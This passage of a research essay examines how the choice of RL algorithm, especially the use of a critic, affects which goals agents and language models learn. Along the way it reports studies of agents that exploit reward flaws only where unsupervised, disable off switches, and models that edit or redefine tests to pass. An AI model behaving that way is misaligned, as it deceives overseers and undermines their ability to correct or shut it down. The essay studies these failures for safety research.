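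$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}+c\,\big(V(s)-R\big)^2,$$

where c is the weight on the value loss. At λ = 1 the same number, R − V, drives both parts. The policy loss multiplies it by the direction that makes the sampled action more likely. The value loss multiplies it by the direction that raises the prediction for that state, and so trains the shared layers to represent whatever predicts reward, whether or not it helps to choose an action.

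*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) shows how a critic can hurt a policy that shares its network. In the Procgen game Ninja, the goal is always to the right and reaching it earns 10 points. Two training levels open with equivalent scenes, so the best action is the same in both, but a trained agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50. If a reward loses 1% of its value with each step, the opening scenes would be worth about 7.9 and 6.1 points. The opening scene doesn't show how long the level is, so the critic can get both values right only by memorizing cues such as the background, which is black in the short level and blue in the long one. Because the network is shared, the policy then builds on features that are irrelevant in a new level.

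Their remedy, DAAC, trains a separate value network. The policy network gets an extra head that predicts the advantage, which depends much less than value does on how much of the level remains. A second version, IDAAC, also trains the policy's features so that they don't reveal which of two scenes came first. The researchers trained on 200 levels of each Procgen game and tested on newly generated ones, with ten runs per method. The table scales each column so that PPO scores 100. PPG, an earlier method, mostly trains the two networks separately but periodically trains the policy network to predict value as well.

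| Method | Does value prediction train the policy network? | Score, training levels | Score, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes, at every update | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | Yes, in occasional separate phases | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | No | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | No | 132.2 | 163.7 |

Two further comparisons, on four games, suggest that the value loss itself contributes to poor generalization. Replacing DAAC's advantage head with a value head, while keeping the separate value network, lowered scores on new levels. An ordinary shared network with an added advantage head also scored lower than DAAC on new levels. Raileanu and Fergus found that PPO agents trained on more levels predicted value less accurately and generalized better, which they read as a sign that accurate prediction goes with overfitting. This evidence is weaker, because extra levels make memorization harder and generalization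 easier whether or not the networks share weights.

Garcin and colleagues argue that sharing a network between the actor and the critic forces a compromise, because the best features for acting and for predicting differ. In their example, an agent inspecting parts on an assembly line needs to know only whether the current part is defective to act well, but it needs to know how many parts are left to predict its reward. An agent that knew only how many parts were left would do best to reject everything. The table shows how the features of PPO's actor and critic changed when each had its own network instead of sharing one.

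| Information in the features about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one scene to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two scenes are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The evidence on separating the policy and value networks is mixed. Raileanu and Fergus cite earlier work in which plain separation made training drastically worse, because the policy's own gradients are sparse and noisy and the value loss had been supplying better ones. Garcin and colleagues found that separated PPO scored higher than shared PPO on both training and new levels, even when the shared network had four times as many parameters. It is unclear from the two papers why these results differ. PPG also does well, even though it trains the policy network to predict value. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to its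 larger and more varied batches, which favour value information that holds across levels over information specific to one level.

None of these experiments measured goals. The agents faced new levels with the same objective, so a lower score could mean only that they played worse. A shared critic might still affect a goal. In the coding example, the shared layers would learn to represent anything that predicts passing the tests, including whether the model can edit the test file, and the policy could then learn to act on that feature more easily. One could test this directly by training the same CoinRun agent with shared and with separate networks and then moving the coin.

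### How often language models share weights

In reinforcement learning from images, the policy and value function usually share weights, according to *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). For language models, they are usually separate. *Crystal* (2023) describes separate policy, value and reward models as the convention in PPO, but uses one set of weights for all three, which saves memory and time.

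Sharing one network between the policy and the critic can save a lot of training time and memory. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) applied PPO to OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. Training with a separate critic network reached about the same reward as training with a small value head on the policy's network, but took 35% longer and used 83% more memory. *CLaaS* (2026), which continually updates an 8-billion-parameter language model, also adds a value head to the policy's network and trains it at the policy's learning rate.

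Some developers let the critic read the actor's features but stop the value loss from changing them. *ADAPT* (2026), which trains a navigation model for unlit industrial sites, does this to avoid interference while the critic is still adjusting to the scale of the rewards. Such a critic affects the policy's weights only through the advantages, just as a separate critic would. Whether two networks share weights therefore matters less than whether the value loss can update the shared part.

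### Using the critic while the model writes

A developer can also keep the critic. *Don't throw away your value model!* proposes using PPO's value model to guide Monte Carlo tree search. The policy suggests likely next tokens, and the critic scores the resulting partial responses. The search then explores the promising branches further before choosing a token.

If the policy gives token X a probability of 80% and token Y 20%, plain sampling usually produces X. But if the critic predicts a reward of 0.3 after X and 0.9 after Y, a search that gives the critic enough weight will choose Y. Two systems with identical policies can therefore behave differently, so by the behavioural definition the learned goal is a property of the policy and critic together.

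In the coding example, editing the test file always passes, while some repairs fail. An accurate critic would therefore score a response that has started editing the test file higher than one that has started a repair. On every prompt, the critic's higher scores for edits would then compete with the policy's 200-to-1 preference for repairs, inherited from the reference model. Search also selects for whatever the critic overrates, much as the policy in *Unlocking the Critic* did with length.

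### Whether the policy ever sees the reward

These distinctions help to settle an exchange in the comments on *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post argues that reward is a means of selecting a model's parameters and that the model never receives it. On this view, reinforcement learning is more like breeding dogs that sit on command than giving a dog biscuits for sitting. In CoinRun, reward selected equally for moving towards the coin and for always moving right.

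One commenter replied that actor-critic methods include a value function, which may "see" the rewards directly. The post's author answered that this changes nothing for the policy network in methods such as PPO, which only observes its environment and acts, because the advantages are used later, when the optimizer updates the weights. A further comment objected that actors and critics commonly share weights, so the critic's gradients give the actor all the reward information it needs for most practical purposes.

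The claim fits PPO with a separate critic, which is the usual case for language models, as well as critic-free methods. The policy doesn't receive the reward as an input, but its weights may still learn something about reward because every advantage depends on the reward.

The objection applies to shared networks in which the value loss updates the common layers, as in CLaaS and many game-playing agents. The policy in these networks does have features that predict reward. But "all the information it needs" is an overstatement, because in Procgen much of that information was specific to individual training levels and useless elsewhere. A policy can also have features that predict reward without choosing actions in order to get reward.

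The author conceded that the tree search used by MuZero, a game-playing program, does "want" plans that score highly according to MuZero's value function. The same would apply to a language model that uses its critic in a search.

### Value information without a critic

Several results suggest that policies trained without a critic also contain information about value, so they may differ less from policies trained with a critic. One such result is the identity that Kang and colleagues use to compute token values from the policy and its reference model. Others concern the training signal and the policy's internal activations.

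*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) examines how GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same credit, changes the probabilities of individual tokens. Successful and failed responses have similar proportions of tokens that become more likely. The proposed explanation is that opposing updates cancel on tokens found in both kinds of response, so tokens specific to success are reinforced most. The tokens that training made more likely also had higher value than those it made less likely, even within failed responses. Whole-response rewards can therefore produce some of the token-level credit that a critic is meant to provide.

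Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, make a more theoretical argument, which they summarize as "*critic-free* does not mean *value-free*". Their central quantity is the value gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the model's internal state would most increase expected future reward. They start with an idealized model whose outputs are continuous, so that a small change in one state causes a small change in everything that follows. If R_t is the reward still to come, then

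$$g_t=\frac{\partial R_t}{\partial s_t},\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[g_t\mid s_t=s\big]=\frac{\partial V(s)}{\partial s}.$$

The training software computes the first expression as it works backwards from the reward through the states. The second expression shows that the average of the first is the value gradient, although no network predicted V.

Real language models choose discrete tokens, and the software cannot differentiate through a random draw. Asadulaev and colleagues point out that in a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, attention layers connect each position directly to earlier ones, so credit for later tokens can flow back to earlier internal states without passing through the draw. They bound the credit this path misses at each step by a constant times √(H/log N), where H is the entropy (randomness) of the next-token choice and N is the vocabulary size. With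 100,000 tokens, the square root is about 0.03 when H is 0.01, and 0.25 when the model is evenly split between two tokens. The approximation is therefore worst where the next token is uncertain, which is also where a difference in goals would show. The errors also add up along a response and can grow at each step, so the guarantee may be very loose for long answers.

Even if the hypothesis is right, the value gradient exists only while the optimizer computes an update. The finished policy stores neither the gradient nor the discarded critic. Asadulaev and colleagues use the theory to predict the stage of pretraining at which reinforcement learning will raise reward most, which is a question about capability.

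*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a policy contains value information. Its method, POISE, replaces the critic with a probe, a linear regression that predicts the average reward on the current prompt. The probe's inputs are the policy's internal activations at the end of the prompt and at the end of the reasoning, along with the entropy of the tokens that the policy wrote.

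Using a prediction based on a response as the baseline for that same response's update would break the baseline identity. POISE therefore samples two responses to each prompt and computes each one's baseline from the other's activations. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 50.1% with the full method and 40.7% when each response supplied its own baseline. PPO with a full-size critic reached 49.3%.

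Sampling only two responses per prompt also lets a batch of fixed size include more prompts. This reduces the part of the gradient's variance that comes from differences between prompts. That part is proportional to the number of responses per prompt, so it is four times as large with eight responses as with two. When a model was trained on six kinds of task, POISE averaged 58.1% over 17 benchmarks, compared with 56.8% for DAPO with eight responses per prompt and 56.4% for RLOO with two. The margins were similar for a second model.

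Choi and colleagues also compared the probe's predictions with a separately trained critic's, on models with up to 120 billion parameters. The probe was often more accurate, but it had the advantage of access to a sampled response, which the critic lacked. The probe's accuracy held steady during training as the policy changed.

The activations of these policies therefore contain a good estimate of how likely the model is to succeed on a prompt. But being able to read this estimate with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it, since it could be a by-product of representing how hard a problem is. To find out, researchers would have to alter the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's choices change. POISE also predicts only one value for the whole prompt, so it doesn't rank possible next steps, and a model would need such a ranking to choose between them by value.

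The rewards in these experiments came from programs that check answers, so the correct answers and the rewarded answers were nearly always the same. A probe trained on this data cannot show whether the activations represent correctness or reward, just as the original CoinRun levels could not show whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the right-hand end of the level. In the coding example, one could test this by applying the probe to responses that pass by editing the test file. A high prediction would suggest that the activations represent passing the tests, and a low one would suggest that they represent a working program.

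## Same behaviour in training, different goals outside it

CoinRun counts against premise 3, that behaviour at the optimum fixes the learned goal, because agents with different goals can do equally well on its training levels. But this doesn't show that the choice of algorithm matters. When several goals satisfy the objective equally well, the network's architecture, chance or the algorithm could determine which one the agent learns. Even if premise 3 is false, PPO and RLOO could still favour the same goal.

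### An actor and a critic with different goals

In CoinRun, the actor and the critic misgeneralized differently. Langosco and colleagues recorded the critic's value predictions for 950 images from different stages of its levels, with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had learned to associate reward with the wall at the end.

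To check whether the actor had learned the same thing, the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall. The agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic's prediction peaked just before it. An actor that sought the states its critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases, and their training signals may explain the difference. The critic learned to predict a value for every screen, and the end wall was a reliable sign of a high value. The actor learned from advantages, which favoured moves that brought the reward closer, and on every training level these were mostly moves to the right. No training level had anything beyond the wall, so the actor was never trained to stop there.

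The actor and critic also shared most of their network, and λ was 0.95, so the critic's predictions entered the actor's advantages. The actor still did not adopt the critic's target, so inspecting the critic would have given the wrong answer about what the agent was pursuing.

In a second game, the agent earned reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. The reward did not favour colour over shape, so the preference came from the network or the training procedure. In a third game, the agent earned reward for opening chests. Each chest used up a key, and keys were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although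 it needed only half.

Langosco and colleagues argue that whether an agent learns a proxy instead of the intended goal depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm. They expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or provide more frequent feedback. They used PPO in every game, so they could not separate the algorithm's effect from the model's.

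The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a different algorithm, ACE, learned to go for the coin. However, ACE also continued to learn, without reward, on levels with the coin in new places. The standard agent did not learn from those levels, so the result could be due to the extra data instead of the way ACE learns from reward.

### Which perfect controller training finds

Ties are easier to study in a problem with a known set of optimal solutions. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, examine a controller that has to bring a system's state to zero. The state x changes at each step according to

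$$x_{h}=Ax_{h-1}+Bu_{h-1},\qquad u_{h-1}=Kx_{h-1},$$

where A describes how the system moves by itself, B describes how the control u affects it, and K is the controller that training adjusts. The cost is the sum of the squared distances from zero over a fixed number of steps. A controller is optimal if it sends every starting state used in training to zero in one step. If training uses too few starting states to cover all directions, infinitely many controllers do this, and they can behave in any way at all from other starting states.

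A two-dimensional example shows how training selects one of the controllers that fit the training runs equally well. Suppose that every training run starts at the point (1, 0), the controller begins by doing nothing, and the cost is summed over two steps. In one system, the state stays where it is unless the controller acts. Starting from (1, 0), the state never moves in the direction of (0, 1), so the gradient never changes what the controller does there, and the trained controller still does nothing at (0, 1).

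A second system swaps its two coordinates at every step. Early in training, the state moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the controller learns from that point too. With small learning steps, training ends with a controller that sends (1, 0) to zero and shrinks (0, 1) to about 75% of its length. Both systems' controllers are perfect on the training task, but the second has also learned part of the solution for a state it never started from.

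Razin and colleagues prove general versions of both results. The controller does not extrapolate to new starting states if the system explores too little from the training states, and it can extrapolate perfectly in a system they designed to encourage exploration. For randomly generated systems, the controller extrapolates to some extent on average. They also found the effect in experiments with nonlinear systems and neural-network controllers.

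Razin and colleagues studied one method, plain gradient descent on the exact cost. The final controller depends on which states the system passed through during training, even though the candidate controllers all have the same cost. This suggests that two algorithms with different exploration could reach different controllers, but the study did not test this. Failure from a new starting state also shows a lack of skill rather than a different goal.

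### When someone overrides the agent

Algorithms that learn the same policy in an ordinary environment can learn different ones when someone interferes with the agent's actions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, the operator then has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. The designers want the robot to keep fetching boxes, because the shutdowns are not part of its task.

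Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, treat the shutdowns differently. Both update their estimate Q(s, a) of an action's future reward towards the reward r plus the estimated value of the next step, discounted by γ, but they use different next actions:

$$\text{Q-learning: }\;r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad\text{Sarsa: }\;r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Sarsa updates its estimates using the next action taken, even if the operator imposed it. Its estimate for going outside averages successful trips and shutdowns, which gives about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, whether or not the robot got to take it. Its estimate is about 1, so the robot keeps going out.

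Orseau and Armstrong call an algorithm safely interruptible if the agent eventually acts as though nobody would interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa does not. Sarsa gains it with a small change to its update, which then draws the next action from the agent's own policy instead of using the action that was carried out. The proofs assume finitely many states, endless exploration, and a chance of interruption that does not rise too quickly. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which include REINFORCE and descendants such as PPO and GRPO, can easily be made safely interruptible.

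*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to any rule that changes an agent's actions. It compared Q-learning, the two versions of Sarsa, and an evolution strategy, which varies the policy and keeps the changes that raise total reward. These methods have equivalent objectives when no rule modifies the actions.

In the main test, an agent chooses whether to do a task in reality or in a simulation, and whether to complete it honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 2 in reality and 0 in simulation, while the exploit earns 3 in reality and 1 in simulation. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in that simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3. To ensure exploration, the environment sends the agent to the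 setting it did not choose 10% of the time.

The table shows the policies that each algorithm learned in all 100 of its training runs. The rewards in the last column follow from the rules above.

| Algorithm | Where the agent goes | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Sarsa, next action from its own policy | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
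| Sarsa, next action as carried out | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

Behaving well both where the supervisor checks and where it doesn't would earn 1.8. The evolution strategy earns more by behaving well only where the supervisor checks. Q-learning earns the least, but Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably preferable because its attempts to exploit the flaw are obvious to the supervisor.

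The same split appeared in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent unless it disabled an off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky, which gave a small reward but made its later actions mostly random. Q-learning and the first version of Sarsa left the switch alone and drank the whisky. The other two disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Ignoring modifications is safer with the off switch but worse with the whisky.

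These differences come from which next action the value estimates assume, not from whether the algorithm has a critic, since Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa all learn such estimates. REINFORCE, which has no critic, appeared only in an additional experiment, where the agent chose among rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and the environment favoured whichever options the agent's policy made unlikely. Unlike any other method, REINFORCE split its probability almost evenly between the rewards of 1 and 0. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work.

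Overrides could nonetheless make the choice of baseline matter for policy-gradient methods, because the baseline identity from the first section requires that the policy itself chooses the actions. Suppose a policy chooses X or Y with equal probability, an overseer always replaces X with Y, and Y earns 0.5. If the trainer credits the action that was carried out, every update changes the probability of Y in proportion to 0.5 minus the baseline. A baseline of 0.3 makes Y steadily more likely, and a baseline of 0.7 makes it less likely. A running average and a critic whose errors differ in this way would push the policy in different directions even on average.

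A trainer can avoid this by crediting the action the policy sampled, which restores the identity. But the overrides then become part of the policy's environment, and the policy can learn to avoid them, as the evolution strategy did. Trainers could face the same choice with a language model if a filter replaces some of its tokens or tool calls during training.

### Incentives that some algorithms do not pick up

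The choice of algorithm can also determine whether an agent learns to change its future inputs. A news recommender can become more accurate by predicting clicks better, or by changing its users until their clicks are easier to predict. Designers normally want only the first, but a reward for accuracy encourages both. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden when the learner behaves as if it did not exist. They designed simple tests to find out which algorithms lead a learner to act on such incentives.

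In the reinforcement-learning test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should count only the current round and always defect.

REINFORCE passed this test, but it often failed when combined with population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of agents from the best fifth. Each agent still learned only from its current reward. But agents that happened to cooperate got higher rewards in later rounds, so the selection step kept them. Larger populations and more frequent selection made failures more common.

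Without any selection step, Q-learning failed in three of five runs that differed only in their random seeds. In the failed runs, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time. This happened because an agent's current move usually matches its previous one. An agent that has been defecting keeps earning −0.5, which lowers its estimate of the value of defecting until cooperation looks better. While it cooperates, occasional random defections earn +0.5 and gradually raise that estimate until the agent switches back, but steady losses then soon lower it again. The two estimates therefore stay close together, and the agent spends most of its time cooperating.

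Krueger and colleagues found similar effects in a toy model of news recommendation. Population-based training made the system more accurate, but it made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Moving agents between copies of the environment, so that no agent benefits from its own earlier actions, prevented most failures in the simple tests but did not work well in the news model.

They conclude that a performance measure specifies the ends of training, while the choice of algorithm helps specify the means. These experiments are the clearest cases of an algorithm's design changing what an agent pursues when the reward stays the same. But the designs differ in how they handle future rewards or select among agents, and these differences are much larger than the one between PPO at λ = 1 and RLOO. None of the experiments isolates the effect of a critic.

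### Matched comparisons in language models

The direct test for language models would train the same starting model with the same reward and prompts, changing only the algorithm, and then measure behaviour beyond the training task. A search of arXiv for papers since June 2025 that compare PPO, GRPO, RLOO or DPO and measure reward hacking found only one matched comparison, and none of its algorithms has a critic. The search did not cover sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or emergent misalignment (harmful behaviour elsewhere after training on a narrow task), so matched comparisons of those behaviours may exist.

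Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, ran the matched comparison on Qwen3-VL models, which take both images and text. The task was to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. All runs at a given model size started from the same fine-tuned model. The researchers then used a deliberately bad reward that gave +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for any other response. A much larger model classified whether each response was reward hacking.

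| Algorithm | Hacking rate, 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% at all three sizes | | |
| RLOO | 67–68% at all three sizes | | |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 48.5% | 45.5% |

The algorithms differ greatly, and their ranking depends on model size. Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower rate to the way it divides by the group's standard deviation, which dilutes extreme rewards. If one response in a group of eight uses the phrase, RLOO gives it an advantage of 6 and GRPO gives it 2.65. They found that RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest, and recommend GRPO when developers are unsure how reliable a reward is.

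These hacking rates are poor evidence about learned goals, however. The best policy under this reward is to answer every question with the refusal phrase, whichever algorithm is used. A lower hacking rate may therefore mean only that a run was still further from that policy. The comparison also includes no situation where earning reward requires something other than the phrase, so it cannot distinguish a model that pursues reward from one that has acquired a habit of refusing.

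In the same paper, the reward mattered at least as much as the algorithm. With a less extreme reward that scored only the form of the response and strongly encouraged refusals, the 2-billion-parameter model hacked in 42.6% of cases. Adding a check against the reference answer reduced this to 25.5%. Without that check, a 32-billion-parameter model hacked in 18.3% of cases.

Yao and colleagues also introduce a measure that could help compare algorithms, the rate of hacking among responses that earned more reward than the starting model's. If this rate is higher than the overall hacking rate, training is creating new failures instead of preserving old ones. It was higher for several combinations of reward and model size.

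*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) comes close to a matched comparison. It tests a way to detect reward hacking from how little reasoning a model needs. The main experiments train models with RLOO, and an appendix repeats them with GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter model. The detection score rose under both algorithms once the model began to use a loophole. In models without a loophole, the score stayed flat under RLOO and fell under GRPO, and the paper interprets the fall as less reliance on shortcuts. The experiments were meant to check the detector, so the difference is only a hint that the two algorithms lead to different habits.

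*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) includes an algorithm with a critic, but it compares reasoning performance rather than learned goals. It hypothesizes that GRPO's length averaging could lead a model to give the required answer without full reasoning, but many PPO implementations also average over length.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) keeps the algorithm fixed and changes the objective. Models trained with GRPO on coding tasks learned to define their own test function so that wrong programs would pass. With the training system prompt, they did this in 49.8% of responses. Adding a penalty reduced the rate to almost zero under all four system prompts tested, and the models kept most of their accuracy gains. Because changing the objective alone had such a large effect, a comparison of algorithms must hold every penalty constant.

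### What a fair test would require

A test has to compare policies that differ only in the algorithm that trained them. A good pair is PPO at λ = 1 with a separate critic and the same program with the critic's prediction replaced by a leave-one-out average of the group's rewards. Repeating the test with a lower λ would show what bootstrapping adds, and a third version in which the policy and critic share weights would show the effect of the value loss. Standard PPO and standard GRPO are a worse pair because GRPO also divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can make forecasts overconfident.

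The test should compare the policies at the same training reward instead of after the same number of steps. Otherwise, an algorithm that learns slowly will look safer, as GRPO may have done in the experiment with the refusal phrase. The policies should also be at a similar KL divergence from the reference model. Two policies can earn the same reward even if one makes only a few targeted changes and the other also acquires many unrelated habits, which would show up in new situations.

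Comparing algorithms at equal KL divergence from the starting policy could hide a real difference between them, because an algorithm might affect goals by moving the policy further from where it started. A careful study would therefore also report results from when developers would normally stop training with each algorithm.

DPO is harder to include in the comparison because it trains directly on preference data, as *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) describes. When the set of preferences is fixed, the model cannot discover a loophole during training that appears in none of them. If DPO produced less reward hacking, the data could be the reason, so DPO and the other algorithms would need to be compared on responses from the same source.

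The starting model's habits also matter. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies when agents abandon a familiar action that has stopped working. Training on outcomes moved the agents towards the best policy only if they already tried the better action sometimes. When the researchers made switching rare in the data used before reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning made it rarer still. A fair test should therefore report how often the starting model shows each behaviour of interest.

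Finally, the researchers need new situations in which the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. The coding model from earlier sections might have learned to pass the tests or to make the program work. The researchers could give it a test that requires a wrong output, in a project where it can't edit the test file. A model that aims to pass would write a special case to produce that output, while one that aims for a working program would leave the test failing and might point out the error.

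Testing a model in one situation is rarely enough to show which goal it learned. In CoinRun, the agent's behaviour after the coin was moved had more than one explanation. Similarly, the coding test would not distinguish a model whose goal is a working program from one that has a habit of leaving tests alone. Researchers should choose the situations and write down the behaviour they expect from each goal before they see the results. Otherwise, they may choose the goal that best fits one algorithm's behaviour.

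### Differences between seeds

Two runs of the same algorithm can learn different goals. If these differences are as large as those between algorithms, comparing one run of each gives very little evidence about the algorithm's effect. Testing a single model on thousands of prompts measures that model precisely but doesn't show what another run would produce.

The experiments above differ in how consistent their results were across runs. Langlois and Everitt got the same policy in all 100 runs of each algorithm, and Langosco and colleagues found the same misgeneralization across several seeds. But in the test by Krueger and colleagues, the Q-learning runs split three to two, and the language models trained on random rewards changed in different directions in different runs.

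How much the random seed matters probably depends on how training selects a goal. The seed matters little when the algorithms have different targets, as with overridden actions, because each algorithm reliably reaches its own. It also matters little when one candidate goal is much easier to learn, as moving right seems to be in CoinRun. It matters most when nothing strongly favours either goal, so chance events early in training determine which one is learned. Comparing PPO at λ = 1 with RLOO could easily be such a case, because their updates agree on average.

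Rare behaviours make the problem worse. Suppose a starting model edits the test file once in a million attempts, and training samples 500,000 responses. If the rate did not change, about 61% of runs would never sample an edit, so reinforcement could not act on it. In the other runs, one successful edit could be enough to make edits more common. Some runs would then cheat and others wouldn't, whichever algorithm was used. At a starting rate of one in a thousand, each run would sample about 500 edits, and results would vary much less between seeds.

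A few runs of each algorithm are not enough to distinguish these effects from an effect of the algorithm. Suppose three of five runs fail with one algorithm and none of five with another. If the two algorithms were equally prone to failure, three failures among the ten runs would all fall on the same algorithm one time in six. A common rule of thumb for comparing averages is that each group needs about 16(σ/Δ)² runs, where σ is the standard deviation across runs and Δ is the difference to be detected. If the hacking rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across seeds, detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 16 runs of each algorithm.

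That takes a lot of compute for a large language model but is feasible for a small one. CoinRun would take even less, at about 30 hours on a single GPU per run in the experiments by Langosco and colleagues. Researchers should also report every run instead of only the best one. Choosing the run with the highest score is a selection step like the one in population-based training, and it can favour a goal that the algorithm does not.

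## Why laboratories dropped the critic and why some are bringing it back

Matched comparisons of learned goals are rare, but developers of language models have moved away from critics and partly back again, and each move was an opportunity to compare models trained both ways. In their papers, the developers give reasons for the moves and measure some of the effects. This history comes mostly from developers who publish their training methods, so it may be different at companies that do not.

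### From PPO to group averages

Early systems for learning from human feedback relied mainly on PPO. In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Cohere, gave two reasons for abandoning it.

The first reason is memory. PPO can keep four networks in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. A network in training needs about four times the space of a frozen one, because it stores its weights, their gradients and two running averages for the Adam optimizer. If all four networks are the same size, the policy and the critic take four units each and the frozen reference and reward models take one each, so removing the critic frees about 40% of this memory. When a program checks the answers and there is no KL penalty, training needs neither frozen network, and the critic takes up half the total.

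The second reason is that PPO is sensitive to its settings and takes specialist knowledge to tune well. Ahmadian and colleagues argued that its safeguards suit agents that learn from scratch better than they suit language models, which start out competent. In their tests on dialogue and summarization, a basic policy-gradient method beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, the share of comparisons that a method's responses win.

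These experiments are clearer evidence against bootstrapping than against critics, because vanilla policy gradient, one of the basic methods described, drops bootstrapping but keeps a critic as its baseline.

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO, which uses group averages instead of a critic. According to Wei and colleagues, the open-source community then largely abandoned critics, citing their memory use, added code complexity and unreliable value estimates. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) name two other prominent methods that use group averages: GSPO, which Alibaba uses for its Qwen models, and ByteDance's DAPO. They call the shift "largely pragmatic", because critics take a lot of compute at this scale and often fail when a long response earns a single reward at the end.

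### Long tasks and the return of the critic

Some of the researchers behind DAPO also published a method with a critic, *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). It adds seven techniques to PPO, and they reported that it outperformed GRPO and DAPO on competition mathematics. Two of the techniques address known weaknesses of critics. One is pretraining the critic before the policy starts to change, which reduces the critic's errors in the early updates. The other is the length-dependent λ that Wei and colleagues later adopted.

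Agents that use tools gave developers a stronger reason to restore the critic. A coding agent may finish one attempt in a minute and take an hour on the next. Asynchronous training avoids idle hardware by updating the policy as attempts arrive, but GRPO can't use an attempt until the slowest member of its group has finished. By then the policy has changed, so the early attempts are out of date. Some environments also allow only one attempt at each task, so a group can't be formed.

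Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore sample one response per prompt and use a critic for the baseline. They had to change how the critic learns to make this work:

- The critic gets two updates for every update to the policy, so that it can keep up.
- Its attention layers stay frozen, because they caused most of the instability.
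- The advantage calculation skips over text that the environment wrote, since the policy did not choose it.
- The critic goes through extensive pretraining before reinforcement learning starts.

SAO became part of the training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. A smaller model with 30 billion parameters solved 29.8% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified after training with SAO, compared with 27.0% after training with GRPO and 23.0% before reinforcement learning.

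Most of SAO's improvement over GRPO on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems came from a rule that ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since sampling. GRPO scored 84.2% before its training collapsed, GRPO with this rule scored 93.5%, and SAO scored 97.3%. The rule added 9.3 points, and the critic and single responses together added 3.8, or about one problem in 30. A simpler baseline, the average of the last eight rewards on the same prompt, did reasonably well but fell far short of the trained critic.

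The critic's early errors remain a problem, and a follow-up paper, *Li²SAO* (2026), treats the errors of a critic without extensive pretraining as its central challenge. Other researchers keep the single responses but drop the critic again. In *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), Hu, Zhang and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA use the average reward of the whole batch as the baseline and limit how far the policy can drift. Training stayed stable for 6,000 updates on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,450 updates on a 30-billion-parameter one. So although asynchronous training makes groups inconvenient, it does not by itself require a critic.

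### When a critic pays for itself

Whether they favour critics or groups, papers usually compare the two at a single batch size, the number of responses used for each update. Wei and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, varied the batch size across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. At each batch size, PPO and GRPO started from the same policy and differed only in how they computed advantages.

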